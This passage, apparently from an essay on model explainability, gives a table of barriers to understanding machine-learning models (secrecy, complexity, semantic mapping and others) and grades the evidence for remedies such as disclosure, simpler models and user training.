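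Starting with what a person needs to infer is therefore safer than removing every barrier as far as possible. For instance, a court could have an expert examine the bank's full model, but give the applicant only a tested statement about what would have changed her result.

### Remedies for each barrier

In the table, "strong" evidence means a mathematical proof or consistent results from large experiments. "Moderate" means a few experiments or several well-documented cases, and "weak" means small studies, single cases or untested proposals. Most of the evidence concerns whether people understand or can check a model, not whether they make better decisions.

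| Barrier | Explain the model as it stands | Change the model | Improve the audience's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Disclosing features, weights and test results lets outsiders check inputs and count errors. Moderate, from court cases and audits; weak for better decisions. | A short public rule can replace a secret model. Moderate: such rules predict reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS. | Auditors can learn to work out a model from its answers. Strong for weighted sums, weak for large models, and useless if they can't query the model. |
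| Technical illiteracy | Plain language and conversation can make a model easier to understand. Moderate; weak for better decisions, because people may also accept more wrong advice. | Developers can choose models whose charts or tables people misread less often. Moderate. | Short tutorials can reduce overreliance, mainly among people who are already good at the task. Moderate. |
| Complexity | A program can answer a specific what-if question exactly. Strong. Attributions add little or nothing to the average accuracy of decisions. Strong. | People can predict a small model with visible weights more easily. Strong. This does not reliably improve their decisions. Moderate. | Practice may help people follow somewhat larger models, but not millions of weights. Weak. |
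| Semantic mapping | Developers can reword features and look for familiar concepts inside a network. Moderate for some concepts; weak for unnamed patterns and for better decisions. | Developers can split or drop obscure features, or build in human concepts. Moderate, but named concepts can contain hidden information. | People can learn new concepts from examples. Weak: four chess grandmasters improved, but the study had no comparison group. |
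| Missing domain knowledge | Writers can add background facts, if they know which ones the reader lacks. Weak. | Experts can correct a model or limit what it may learn. Weak: they found and could repair the asthma rule, but nobody measured the effect on patients. | Developers and experts can work together, and users can learn from outcomes. Weak: mostly interviews, single cases and correlations. |
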